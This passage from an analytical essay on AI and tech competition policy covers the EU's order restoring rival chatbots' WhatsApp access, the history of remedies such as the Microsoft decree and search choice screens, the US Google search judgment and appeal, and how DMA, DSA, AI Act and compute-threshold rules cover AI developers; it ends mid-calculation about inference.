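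After the European Commission began an antitrust investigation, Meta offered to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. This didn't satisfy the Commission, which threatened in April 2026 to order free access and did so on 9 June (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five working days to comply (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*) and risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it doesn't.

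The order is an interim measure, so the Commission acted before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. It had not used this power since 2019. Teresa Ribera, who heads its competition policy, argued that AI markets move too fast for the Commission to wait, and that companies might have to leave the market before an investigation finished.

Ribera called Meta's fee too high for competitors to sustain. Her statement didn't give the details, but any fee for each message could have this effect. At a hypothetical five cents a message, someone who exchanges twenty messages a week with an assistant would cost its maker more than $4 a month, before computing costs. Many assistants earn nothing from most of their users, and Meta doesn't have to pay to put Meta AI in its own app.

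Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay for it. This is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, which has a very popular app and could do without WhatsApp. It is less convincing about small developers such as the Interaction Company, which the Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* names among the companies in the case. Its assistant, Poke, works through messaging apps, and a start-up like this depends on people not having to install anything new.

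The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that the strain on Meta's systems justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta has to offer the terms that applied before the ban, including free replies to users' messages.

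ChatGPT's growth since the ban is some evidence for Meta's argument that an assistant can do without WhatsApp, at least if it is already well known. It is unknown how much the ban helped Meta AI. If its European use rose suddenly after October 2025 and fell once competitors returned in June 2026, that would suggest people had been using it because WhatsApp offered no other assistant. Meta has said it will appeal. The investigation has no deadline, and the order expires in June 2029 even if the Commission has not reached a decision.

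## Whether remedies against control of distribution have worked

The Commission's orders on Android and WhatsApp are too new to show results, but regulators have tried to loosen control of distribution since the 1990s. The results of those earlier attempts are relevant to where AI rules should aim. Defaults may well decide which assistant most people use, but they would still be a poor target if no order could change that.

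### The Microsoft decree

In the mid-1990s Microsoft worried that Netscape's web browser would become a platform for programs that could run on any computer, so people would need Windows less. Microsoft used its licences to stop PC makers from removing Internet Explorer, and it rewarded internet providers for distributing its browser instead of Netscape's. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998, and the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. In 2001 the appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup. It told the lower court to examine how much the illegal conduct had contributed to Microsoft's position.

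The case ended in a settlement, which a new judge approved in November 2002. It let PC makers install and promote rival browsers and hide the icons for Microsoft's, and barred Microsoft from punishing them for it. Microsoft also had to give other companies the technical information their software needed to work with Windows. This duty extended to makers of server software, even though Microsoft's refusal to disclose such information had played no part in the finding against it, as the U.S. Department of Justice points out in the Google appeal. The settlement ran until May 2011, longer than planned, mainly because Microsoft took years to document its server technology properly.

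Netscape never recovered. Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from roughly 95% when the decree began to less than half when it ended, with most of the loss going to Firefox and Chrome. Windows, the monopoly the case was about, still ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

When the decree expired, the Justice Department claimed some of the credit for increased competition in browsers, media players and similar products. Sceptics point out that Firefox spread mainly through downloads, which would have been possible without the decree. Google promoted Chrome on its home page, but it also made deals with PC makers such as Sony to preinstall the browser, and Microsoft's old licences had discouraged such deals.

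The decree's greatest effect may have been to deter Microsoft from putting rivals at a disadvantage. Internet Explorer had nearly all browser use, and Microsoft could have made Google's search engine awkward to reach from it. In 2007 Google complained that the search tool built into Windows Vista put Google's desktop search program at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose between them. Nobody can measure how many similar moves Microsoft considered and dropped. If there were many, the decree's greatest beneficiary was Google, which later became the defendant in the search case.

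### Windows without a media player

The European Commission tried more directly to separate a product from its distribution. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for building Windows Media Player into Windows, and ordered the company to sell a version of Windows without the player. PC makers could install a rival such as RealPlayer instead.

Microsoft called the new version Windows XP N and charged the same price for it as for the ordinary version. By 2006, according to the company, it had sold 1,787 copies of XP N in Europe and more than 35 million of the ordinary version.

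Microsoft took the poor sales of Windows without Media Player as proof that nobody wanted it. But a PC maker had no reason to pay the same price for less software, especially when it could install RealPlayer on the full version. Sales would have been a better measure of demand if the stripped version had been cheaper. Meanwhile, people moved to Apple's iTunes and to video that played inside web pages, so the market changed for reasons that had little to do with the order.

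### The browser ballot

The Commission's next case against Microsoft, about Internet Explorer, produced the first large choice screen. From March 2010, Microsoft had to show a list of browsers, with the five most popular first in random order, to European Windows users whose default was Internet Explorer. The Commission reported that people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen by November 2010.

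Internet Explorer lost market share in Europe. StatCounter, which estimates browser use from visits to a large network of websites, found that Firefox overtook it there in December 2010, and StatCounter's chief executive partly credited the choice screen. Chrome had about 15% of European browser use that month, three times its share a year earlier. But Chrome also had about 13% in North America, where Microsoft showed no such screen, so most of Chrome's growth in Europe would probably have happened anyway.

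Between May 2011 and July 2012 Microsoft failed to show the browser choice screen to about 15 million users, which it blamed on a technical error, and the Commission later fined it €561 million. Mozilla said that Firefox downloads through the screen had fallen by 63% before Microsoft fixed the problem, and estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads. So the screen did bring people to Firefox. Yet Internet Explorer's share in Europe kept falling throughout the period, so it would have been hard to tell from market shares whether the remedy was running. The Commission seems not to have noticed the failure until the end.

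### Search on Android, in Europe and in Russia

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install Google Search and Chrome, and Google paid some of them not to install any other search engine. The General Court later cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court confirmed that figure on 2 July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), fifteen years after the conduct began.

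The decision required Google to stop but let it decide how. Google began charging phone makers for the app store if they didn't also take Search and Chrome, and from March 2020 it showed a screen on new Android phones where users could choose a search engine. In each country, Google auctioned places on that screen to rival search engines, which bid an amount they would pay for each user who picked them. The three highest bidders appeared beside Google.

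The economist Michael Ostrovsky found in *Choice Screen Auctions* that this design favours search engines that earn a lot from each user over ones that many people want. Suppose, with invented figures, that one engine earns $10 per user by showing many ads, while a better one earns $4. The first can outbid the second even if five times as many people would have picked the second. Little-known services such as Info.com won places across Europe, while DuckDuckGo lost many of its places during 2020. In September 2021, Google stopped charging search engines to appear on the screen and lengthened the list.

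In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo measured the effects of actions against Google's position on Android in several jurisdictions, including the European Economic Area and Russia. Google's share of mobile search fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area. In Russia it fell by more than ten, and nearly all of that share went to Yandex, a Russian search engine.

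Russia's competition authority acted on a complaint from Yandex in 2015 and settled with Google in April 2017. Google gave up its demands for exclusive installation in Russia and agreed to offer a choice of search engines there.

The size of the gap probably has two causes, one of which is the strength of the rival. Yandex already handled more than half of Russian searches across all devices, so many people offered it on their phones had used it for years on a computer. No European engine had a comparable following. This agrees with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people rarely picked Bing from a list unless they had spent some time using it.

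The other cause is that the choice reached people more slowly in Europe. In Russia, Google added it to a Chrome update, so it appeared on phones people already owned. In Europe, the choice screen appeared only when someone set up a new phone. If a third of Android owners replace their phones each year and one in twenty of them picks a rival, rivals gain under two points in the first year and need three years to gain five. But one in twenty is a generous estimate for Europe, and the screen has been there for more than six years, so slow rollout can't explain why Google's share has barely moved.

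### Choice screens under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA has required choice screens since March 2024. Apple has to offer iPhone owners in the EU a list of browsers, and Google has to offer both browsers and search engines on Android.

A University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, which PPC Land reports, found that the DMA's remedies had moved about six million people in the EU to Firefox but left Google with about 90% of search. Six million is a little over 1% of the EU's population, though it is a lot for Firefox. Mozilla sells Firefox's default search position to Google, so most people who switched browsers would have kept using Google's search engine.

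The duty also applies only to a gatekeeper's own browser or search engine, and Apple has no search engine. iPhone owners in Europe are therefore asked to choose a browser but not a search engine, and those who keep Safari still get the search engine that pays Apple to be the default.

The same analysis found that the law had so far helped Firefox and Microsoft's Bing more than European challengers. Well-known companies that already have the engineers to use a new right benefit first.

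### What the American court ordered Google to do

Judge Mehta had this record when he decided on remedies in September 2025. The table lists the main requests from the Justice Department and the states and the outcome of each.

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini | Granted | Lets phone and browser makers work with Google's rivals |
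| Share search data with rivals | Granted in a narrower form | The illegal contracts had kept users' data from rivals |
| Supply search results and text ads to rivals | Granted for five years instead of ten | New search engines need decent results while they build their own |
| Ban payments for default placement | Refused for now | Risk of harm to phone makers, browser makers and their customers |
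| Sell Chrome | Refused | Too weak a link between Google's illegal conduct and its dominance |
| Sell Android if competition had not recovered after five years | Refused | The plaintiffs had never claimed that owning Android harmed competition in search |
| Show choice screens | Refused | Courts should not redesign products, and Europe's screens had moved little |
| Stop Google favouring its own AI products | Refused | Meta, Microsoft and xAI promote their AI in the same way |

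The contract terms go further than a ban on exclusivity. Google can't require a phone maker to take Search or Gemini as a condition of getting the app store, and it can't make payments for one product depend on placement of another. Its paid placement deals can last no more than a year. A phone maker could therefore install Google Search and make ChatGPT its assistant without losing its search income.

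The plaintiffs had not claimed that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default in Chrome. Mehta thought a sale of Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because the browser relies on Google's engineers and systems for sign-in, security and updates. He also applied the 2001 Microsoft ruling, under which a court needs a clearer causal link before it breaks up a company. After two trials he could not find that the illegal contracts explained enough of Google's dominance.

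He acknowledged that a payment ban could cause a "much-needed thaw" by making phone makers look to other search engines for income and perhaps encouraging Apple to build its own. But he expected most phone makers to keep Google at first to avoid annoying their customers, so Google would keep its defaults and save tens of billions of dollars. Those that did switch would probably earn less, since many users would go back to Google and the remaining bidders would offer less.

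Whether a ban on Google's payments works depends on how much phone buyers mind having a rival as the default, which nobody has measured. In the invented auction from the discussion of search payments, Google can pay up to $25 a phone and its rival up to $10. Under a ban, the phone maker can choose Google for nothing or the rival for up to $10. If unhappy customers would cost it $3 a phone, it will switch for any offer above $3. If they would cost it $12, Google keeps the default for free and is richer than before the ban.

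A partial ban would have avoided some of this, but Mehta declined to consider one because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence about it. He said he might revisit the question of the payments if competition did not recover.

### A search case that was also about AI

Generative AI hardly featured in the 2023 trial on whether Google had broken the law. By the 2025 remedies hearing, Mehta wrote, the proceedings were as much about ensuring that Google's dominance "does not carry over into the GenAI space" as about competition among search engines.

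The order therefore benefits AI companies as well as search engines. The plaintiffs wanted it to cover any product that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Google Photos and Gmail. Google wanted a short list of specific products. In the December 2025 opinion that accompanied the final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose to cover products with a main function of answering questions on a wide range of topics. ChatGPT and Gemini fit that description, but a tool that only writes code probably doesn't.

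A company that wants Google's data must become a "qualified competitor". It has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. It must requalify every year. The plaintiffs called the yearly check red tape, but Google persuaded the court that companies might otherwise collect valuable data after giving up any plan to compete. The court named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble qualifying.

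The judgment limits the distribution Google can buy from other companies but hardly restricts what it can do with its own products, so Google can still build Gemini into Chrome and Android. The limits affect a large part of search distribution, because much of Google's search traffic came through Apple. For AI assistants, Google seems to have relied more on its own products.

### Sharing the data instead

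Mehta left the payments in place and relied more heavily on data as a remedy. He cited an analysis of 3.7 million phrases that people searched for in one week, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Google's rivals see few of the rarer searches, so they learn little about how to answer them.

Google must give each qualified competitor a single snapshot of part of its search index, the database from which it draws results. The snapshot lists web addresses, when Google first saw and last visited them, and how likely each is to be spam. It doesn't include the pages, so a rival still has to visit and store them itself. Google must also hand over, at least twice, data on what people searched for and clicked.

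Syndication, in which Google supplies results that a rival shows under its own name, is meant to cover the time the rival needs to catch up. Witnesses said a new company could fairly quickly build an index that answered about 80% of searches, but that the last 20% was much harder. Mehta therefore capped a rival's use of Google's results at 40% of its searches in the first year and set lower caps for later years. He also let Google charge ordinary commercial prices. Brave, a small company with its own index, had warned that very cheap results from Google would attract companies with no reason to build anything and would ruin those that sell their own results.

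The EU is using a different route to make Google share search data. The DMA already required sharing, but Google's first offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly anyone took it up. In July 2026, alongside its Android decision, the Commission specified what Google must provide. Under the terms reported by PPC Land, approved companies get a continuing supply of data on searches, results and clicks, at least seven days old, for up to five years. AI chatbots with a search function qualify if they meet conditions on size and track record. They may use the data to improve how they find web pages but not to train general-purpose models. Google may recover its costs and earn a limited return, and sharing is due to start in January 2027.

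European recipients will get fresher search data than American ones, but the privacy rules remove long searches and searches containing rare words, because these can identify a person. Small companies most need help with those searches. Google says the decision would still expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies. The Commission will review how the data is anonymised every two years.

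Allcott and colleagues estimate that even full access to Google's data would improve Bing's results only modestly, though a smaller company might gain more. This suggests that these remedies will not shift much of the market soon. Mehta expected the effects to take years, and a rival with better results will still have to find users while Google pays to be the default search engine.

### The appeal

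Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and results in the meantime. It said the orders would cause it "irreparable harm" and endanger users' privacy, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Mehta refused, ruling that the request was premature because the licence terms, the safeguards and the list of recipients were still unsettled.

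According to PPC Land (2026), Google accepts most of Mehta's findings of fact in its May opening brief but says that they should have led him to rule in its favour. Its main complaint is about the legal test. Google says that a court should first decide whether conduct is exclusionary and only then ask whether it could have helped to keep a monopoly, because a better product at a better price also helps to keep one.

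Google adds that its contracts with Apple and Mozilla did not forbid them to promote other search engines. If the appeals court agrees, only the Android contracts would be left, and the share of the market that Google closed to rivals would fall from about half to less than a fifth. Google also says the market should include Amazon, Booking.com and other sites where people search for things to buy, which would make Google's share much smaller.

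Google argues that Mehta never determined how much of its position came from the illegal contracts, so he could not know whether the remedies were proportionate. It also argues that there is no basis for helping AI companies, because their products did not exist when it signed the contracts and Mehta called their market highly competitive.

The U.S. Department of Justice answers that no court has required such a calculation, and that a monopolist should not benefit from having made it impossible. It cites a 2025 ruling that let rival app stores offer the apps in Google's store, even though part of that store's advantage came lawfully from being early. On AI, it relies on the Microsoft decree's coverage of server software. Google had also offered to apply the ban on exclusive contracts to AI products, so it had accepted that the remedy could cover them.

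In its own appeal, which concerns the payment ban, the government argues that Mehta should have asked whether the remedy could work without a ban before asking whether a ban would hurt phone makers and consumers. It bases this order on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally bought a large stake in General Motors. The trial judge had let du Pont keep the shares but not the votes, because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court ordered the sale, reasoning that a court may weigh hardship only when choosing among effective remedies.

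Mehta had written of his "hope" that Google would not outbid its AI competitors. The government objects that he made no finding to support this. It adds that he did find that the payments discouraged Apple from entering search, but that his order does not address this. It also argues that if harm to a monopolist's business partners could block a remedy, the longest-lasting monopolies would get the mildest treatment, because more companies would depend on their money.

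The states argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The government's point about the order of questions is strong, because Mehta did say that leaving the payments in place might make his other remedies less effective. Its case that a ban would work is weaker. The government argues that a ban would immediately make phone makers look elsewhere for income, but it does not adequately address the possibility that they would keep Google without being paid. The study Mehta cited predicted a large loss to consumers but, as the government notes, did not try to measure the long-run benefits of competition, which nobody else has measured either.

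The government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. The court had not yet scheduled the argument, which both sides hoped to hold in December. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) puts the usual wait for a decision at about a year after the notice of appeal, which would be early 2027. Even a complete win for the government would not immediately ban the payments, because the government has asked the appeals court only to send the question back to Mehta.

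Meanwhile, Google and the government are arguing in the trial court over how the data sharing and other remedies should work in practice. Google says the government is asking for more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The judgment has been in force since February 2026 and lasts six years, so these arguments use up time in which it could have had an effect.

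### No breakup in advertising technology

Google also lost a case about the technology that places ads on other companies' websites. It supplies the software that many large publishers use to sell their ad space, and it runs the exchange where advertisers bid for that space. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. The government asked the court to make Google sell the exchange.

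In 2026 the judge in the Google ad tech case ordered the company to open up its technology but refused to break up the business. The Justice Department praised the order and left itself room to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

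The refusals matter for distribution because only a breakup changes who owns the phone, the browser or the exchange. If American judges won't order one, enforcers can only seek rules on the owner's behaviour. An owner that still has an incentive to favour its own product can look for ways around those rules, so somebody has to keep monitoring it.

### Why the failures support two opposite readings

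The table counts the years from the start of the disputed conduct until the remedy took effect. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Remedy | Years from conduct to relief | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Microsoft decree, 2002 | About 7 | Internet Explorer fell from about 95% to under half by 2011; Windows kept about nine in ten PCs |
| Windows without Media Player, 2005 | About 6 | 1,787 copies sold by 2006 |
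| EU browser choice screen, 2010 | About 14 | 84 million downloads in under a year; Internet Explorer also fell where there was no screen |
| Russian choice of search engine, 2017 | About 3 | Google lost more than 10 percentage points of mobile search |
| EU Android choice screen, 2020 | About 9 | Google lost less than 1 percentage point |
| DMA choice screens, 2024 | No violation needed | About six million people moved to Firefox; Google kept about 90% of search |
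| US Google search judgment, 2026 | More than 10 | None measured yet |
| EU search-data sharing, due 2027 | No violation needed | None yet |
| US advertising technology order, 2026 | More than 10 | None measured yet |

People who think distribution is the source of Google's power blame the design of these remedies. Most came late, after rivals had shrunk or closed, and the company that had lost the case often designed the details. Predictably, the results included a reduced product sold at the full price and a choice screen with places for sale. The American Antitrust Institute makes the same complaint about the Google judgment, which allowed the payments to continue even though the court had condemned them in its liability opinion.

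People who think Google won on quality argue that regulators have repeatedly offered users a choice, and users have chosen Google. In its brief, Google cites Windows PCs, which come with Edge and Bing, but on which Google still has 80% of searches. Google also says in the brief that Microsoft offered Apple all of the advertising revenue from Bing searches in Safari, and Apple still expected to earn more from Google.

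Market shares after a remedy can't settle whether it worked, since a leader can keep its position because the remedy was badly designed or because its product is popular. The Windows figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of those people had downloaded Chrome because they liked the browser, and Chrome then made Google their default search engine, so their choice is better evidence of a preference in browsers than in search.

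Defaults can also create preferences. After a decade of using only Google, people will pick Google from a list, and both sides will cite the result as evidence. Russia is the most useful case because the list there included a rival that people had been using all along, and many chose it. That suggests choice screens work when a default is holding back a product people already know, but do little to introduce an unfamiliar one.

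AI assistants look more like search in Russia than search in the rest of Europe, because nearly everyone who would see a list of assistants has heard of ChatGPT and many already use it. A choice screen on Android phones might therefore move many people away from Gemini, but most of them would go to OpenAI, which already has more than a billion users. A new assistant that nobody had tried would gain about as much as Info.com did.

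## What compute thresholds and user-based rules can each reach

If a choice screen led Android owners to switch from Gemini to ChatGPT, they would move from a company that the EU regulates as a gatekeeper to one that it does not. OpenAI would still have safety duties under the AI Act because it trains models above the compute threshold, but those duties would not help a small competitor that it shut out.

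Laws of this kind have a trigger, which determines whom they cover, and duties that those companies must carry out. A legislature could pair any trigger with any duty. For example, it could make companies that train very large models share data with rivals, or make companies with very many users test for dangerous abilities. The laws now in force mostly attach safety duties to compute thresholds and access duties to user thresholds. A developer above a compute threshold has to test its model, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can still refuse to supply a competitor, sign exclusive contracts and charge whatever customers will pay.

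### How the DMA chooses gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies only to companies that offer one of ten kinds of service. These services include search engines, browsers, operating systems, messaging, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models or chips. A company that offers one of them is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, businesses depend on the service to reach people, and its position is entrenched or soon will be.

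Because these are matters of judgement, Article 3 adds numbers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these tests:

- **Size:** turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states.
- **Reach:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of the service in the EU.
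- **Duration:** that reach in each of the last three years.

The company then has two months to notify the Commission, which has 45 working days to designate it. The duties apply six months later. A service that first reaches the required size at the start of one year could therefore go nearly four years before it has to comply. By comparison, Gemini's monthly users more than doubled in fifteen months. A compute threshold takes effect much sooner, since a developer can be required to give notice while it is still planning the training run.

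A company that meets the numerical thresholds can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper, and the Commission can investigate and designate one that doesn't meet them. In such an investigation, it considers switching costs, people's reluctance to change, advantages from data, and whether the company can use one business to help another. Two of these factors are close to σ and η in Hovenkamp's model of search defaults, so the law lets the Commission act on the mechanism that critics of compute rules describe.

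Designation can also end. In April 2025 the Commission withdrew Facebook Marketplace's designation, making it the first service to leave the list, because it no longer met the numerical tests. A model above a compute threshold stays above it unless someone raises the threshold, because the number of operations used to train the model never decreases.

A gatekeeper must provide interoperability free of charge and let people easily install rival apps and change default settings. It can't rank its own products above rivals' similar ones. It also has to let people take their data elsewhere, including data their activity generated. If the Commission designated an AI assistant, this duty could cover the memories that make an assistant hard to leave. But none of these articles forbids a gatekeeper from paying another company for default placement, the practice at the centre of the American search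 case.

### Cloud services come under the DMA

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, making them the first cloud services to come under the law (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It had to use an investigation because neither service met the law's numerical tests, as it acknowledged in June (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Those tests suit services that people open themselves. Someone who books a hotel online, for example, may depend on Amazon's data centres without dealing with Amazon.

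The Commission found that the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU and that their proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave. As part of its reasoning, in June it called their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud provider, and it thought both companies were keeping much of the new demand that AI creates.

So a law that people usually discuss as a way to control distribution now covers Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of compute. The Commission opened its investigations only in November 2025, and the companies have until June 2027 to comply, although by the Commission's own account they had led the market for nearly two decades. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft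 criticised the Commission for ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing a rival under the same rules, but the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, also asks for an investigation of Google Cloud in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*. The institute accepts that Google's share is smaller but argues that the cloud business strengthens Google in search, video and AI. Google's omission is conspicuous in AI because Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini.

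It is less clear how much the duties will help AI companies. Amazon and Microsoft can't use a cloud customer's private data to compete with that customer, and they can't make it unduly hard to end a contract. But the duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms of access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, not to cloud services. A laboratory given low priority for chips might try the interoperability duty, but that duty concerns features, not capacity. The Commission opened a separate investigation in November 2025 into whether the present duties suit cloud services, and the Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to amend them.

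### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine or an assistant

A company whose only product is an AI assistant falls under the DMA only if the assistant fits one of the law's ten service categories, as ICLE points out. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* counted seven gatekeepers with 23 services, none of them a virtual assistant. The Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. It did not add generative AI to the categories, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes.

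The law defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only drafts letters doesn't fit this definition until it can also do something like book a restaurant, so assistants become easier to designate as they gain such functions.

Search is the other possible category. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law about illegal content and other risks on large services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under it, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The DSA's threshold is also 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, according to PPC Land's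 *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Companies report these counts themselves, much as developers report their own training compute.

Rules based on user numbers usually deal with access, but the DSA's duties are mostly about risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, OpenAI has to identify and assess the systemic risks that ChatGPT creates in the EU. It must also publish a record of the advertisements it shows and give researchers access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* says that these duties begin in January 2027 and that designation under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched". OpenAI easily meets the DMA's valuation threshold, but the DMA also requires 10,000 business users and three years at the required size, unless the Commission investigates and decides not to wait.

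OpenAI's obligations would depend on the category chosen. As a gatekeeper for search, it would have to share data on searches and clicks with rival search engines. As a gatekeeper for an assistant, it would have to open the functions that the assistant controls and let people choose which search engine it uses. Search Engine Journal reports that a chatbot with a search function can already claim Google's search data if it meets the DMA's definition of a search engine. If OpenAI claims Google's data on that basis, it could later have to share its own on the same basis.

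The DMA requires gatekeepers to show a choice screen when someone first uses their search engine, browser or assistant, but only if the designation decision lists that product. Neither Siri nor Gemini was among the 23 services designated as of April, so Apple and Google did not have to offer people a choice of assistants. Both must still make the default assistant easy to change, because the Commission has designated their operating systems.

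AI can also come under the DMA without a new designation. When a gatekeeper builds AI into a service that is already designated, the duties for that service also apply to the AI, as the law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains. Google's AI summaries are one example, since they appear inside its search engine.

### Safety rules that look at reach, revenue or the company

Some safety laws also use criteria other than compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. They include the model's size, its results on capability tests, the tools it can use and its number of registered end users. The Commission also presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the same number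 as in the DMA.

A widely used small model could therefore come under the AI Act, but its developer would owe the same safety duties as the developer of a large one and would have no new obligation towards competitors. The criterion also fits open-weight models badly. People can download them without registering, so a very popular model may have few registered users.

California's SB 53 uses revenue only to decide how much a developer above the law's compute threshold must do. Apple's revenue is hundreds of times the law's $500 million threshold, but Apple has no obligations under the law for using a model that Google trained.

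*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company itself, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. One argument for this is that many risks aren't tied to a single model. For example, an employee may steal research, or a company may use an unreleased model carelessly to build the next one. A spending test would also cover a company that trained several models just below a compute threshold. But companies and the regulator would have to agree on what counts as AI research, and an efficient developer, possibly DeepSeek, could stay below the spending threshold.

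The simplest approach is to name the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

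Such an agreement names the companies it covers, so coverage doesn't depend on measuring anything. But the list doesn't change when the market does, and its six companies don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, although the best open-weight model is Chinese. A voluntary commitment is also easier to abandon than a law.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Access for rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
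| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision that can consider reach | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep it secure | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | No |
| DSA | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks, publish a record of advertisements, give researchers data | No |
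| DMA | A listed service that meets the size, reach and duration tests, or an investigation | Open device functions, allow changes of default, let people move their data | Yes |
| White House accord | A company's agreement | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor | No |

### Five companies under the same rules

The next table applies the compute thresholds and the DMA to five simplified companies.

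| Company | Compute thresholds | DMA | Left uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory with very large models and no devices | Full safety duties | Only if its assistant counts as a listed service | Slower service for customers it competes with |
| Messaging platform with a smaller model | None, unless the Commission designates the model for its reach | Yes, for the messaging service | Most terms for AI assistants inside the app |
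| Phone maker that licenses its model | None, because the model's developer owes the duties | Yes, for the operating system | Sale of the default position |
| Chip or cloud supplier that trains nothing | None | Possible for cloud, not for chips | Who gets scarce chips |
| Small developer adapting an open-weight model | Usually none | None, but it can claim access from gatekeepers | Misuse of the adapted model |

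WhatsApp shows that a company can be a gatekeeper without having to give a competitor the access it needs. The Commission had already designated WhatsApp under the DMA when Meta banned general-purpose chatbots from it. The DMA requires WhatsApp to let its users exchange messages, pictures and eventually calls with people on other messaging services, but an assistant like Poke isn't a messaging service in that sense. The Commission used ordinary competition law against the ban. In its April review, it said it may do the same with other new practices, so even in Europe some exclusion by gatekeepers will be handled case by case.

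Google trained the model inside the new Siri and owes the safety duties triggered by the compute threshold, while Apple decides what Siri can do on an iPhone and owes the duties of a gatekeeper. If Siri misread a message and sent money to the wrong person, the cause could be a weakness in the model or the way Apple connected it to the payment app. A safety report on the model alone would cover only the first of these.

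A compute rule can cover the cloud supplier if it counts machines instead of models. President Biden's order did this until January 2025 by requiring reports on large clusters, and Ansari takes it as evidence that governments can administer such reporting. But nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to mislead.

Small developers usually fall outside both compute thresholds and user-based rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Few small companies could afford that. The exclusion is deliberate, since the largest risks are assumed to come from the original model, but a small company can still remove the original developer's safeguards.

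### When ability comes from inference

Training thresholds miss the extra ability that a finished model gains from more inference. One way to get it is to run the model many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

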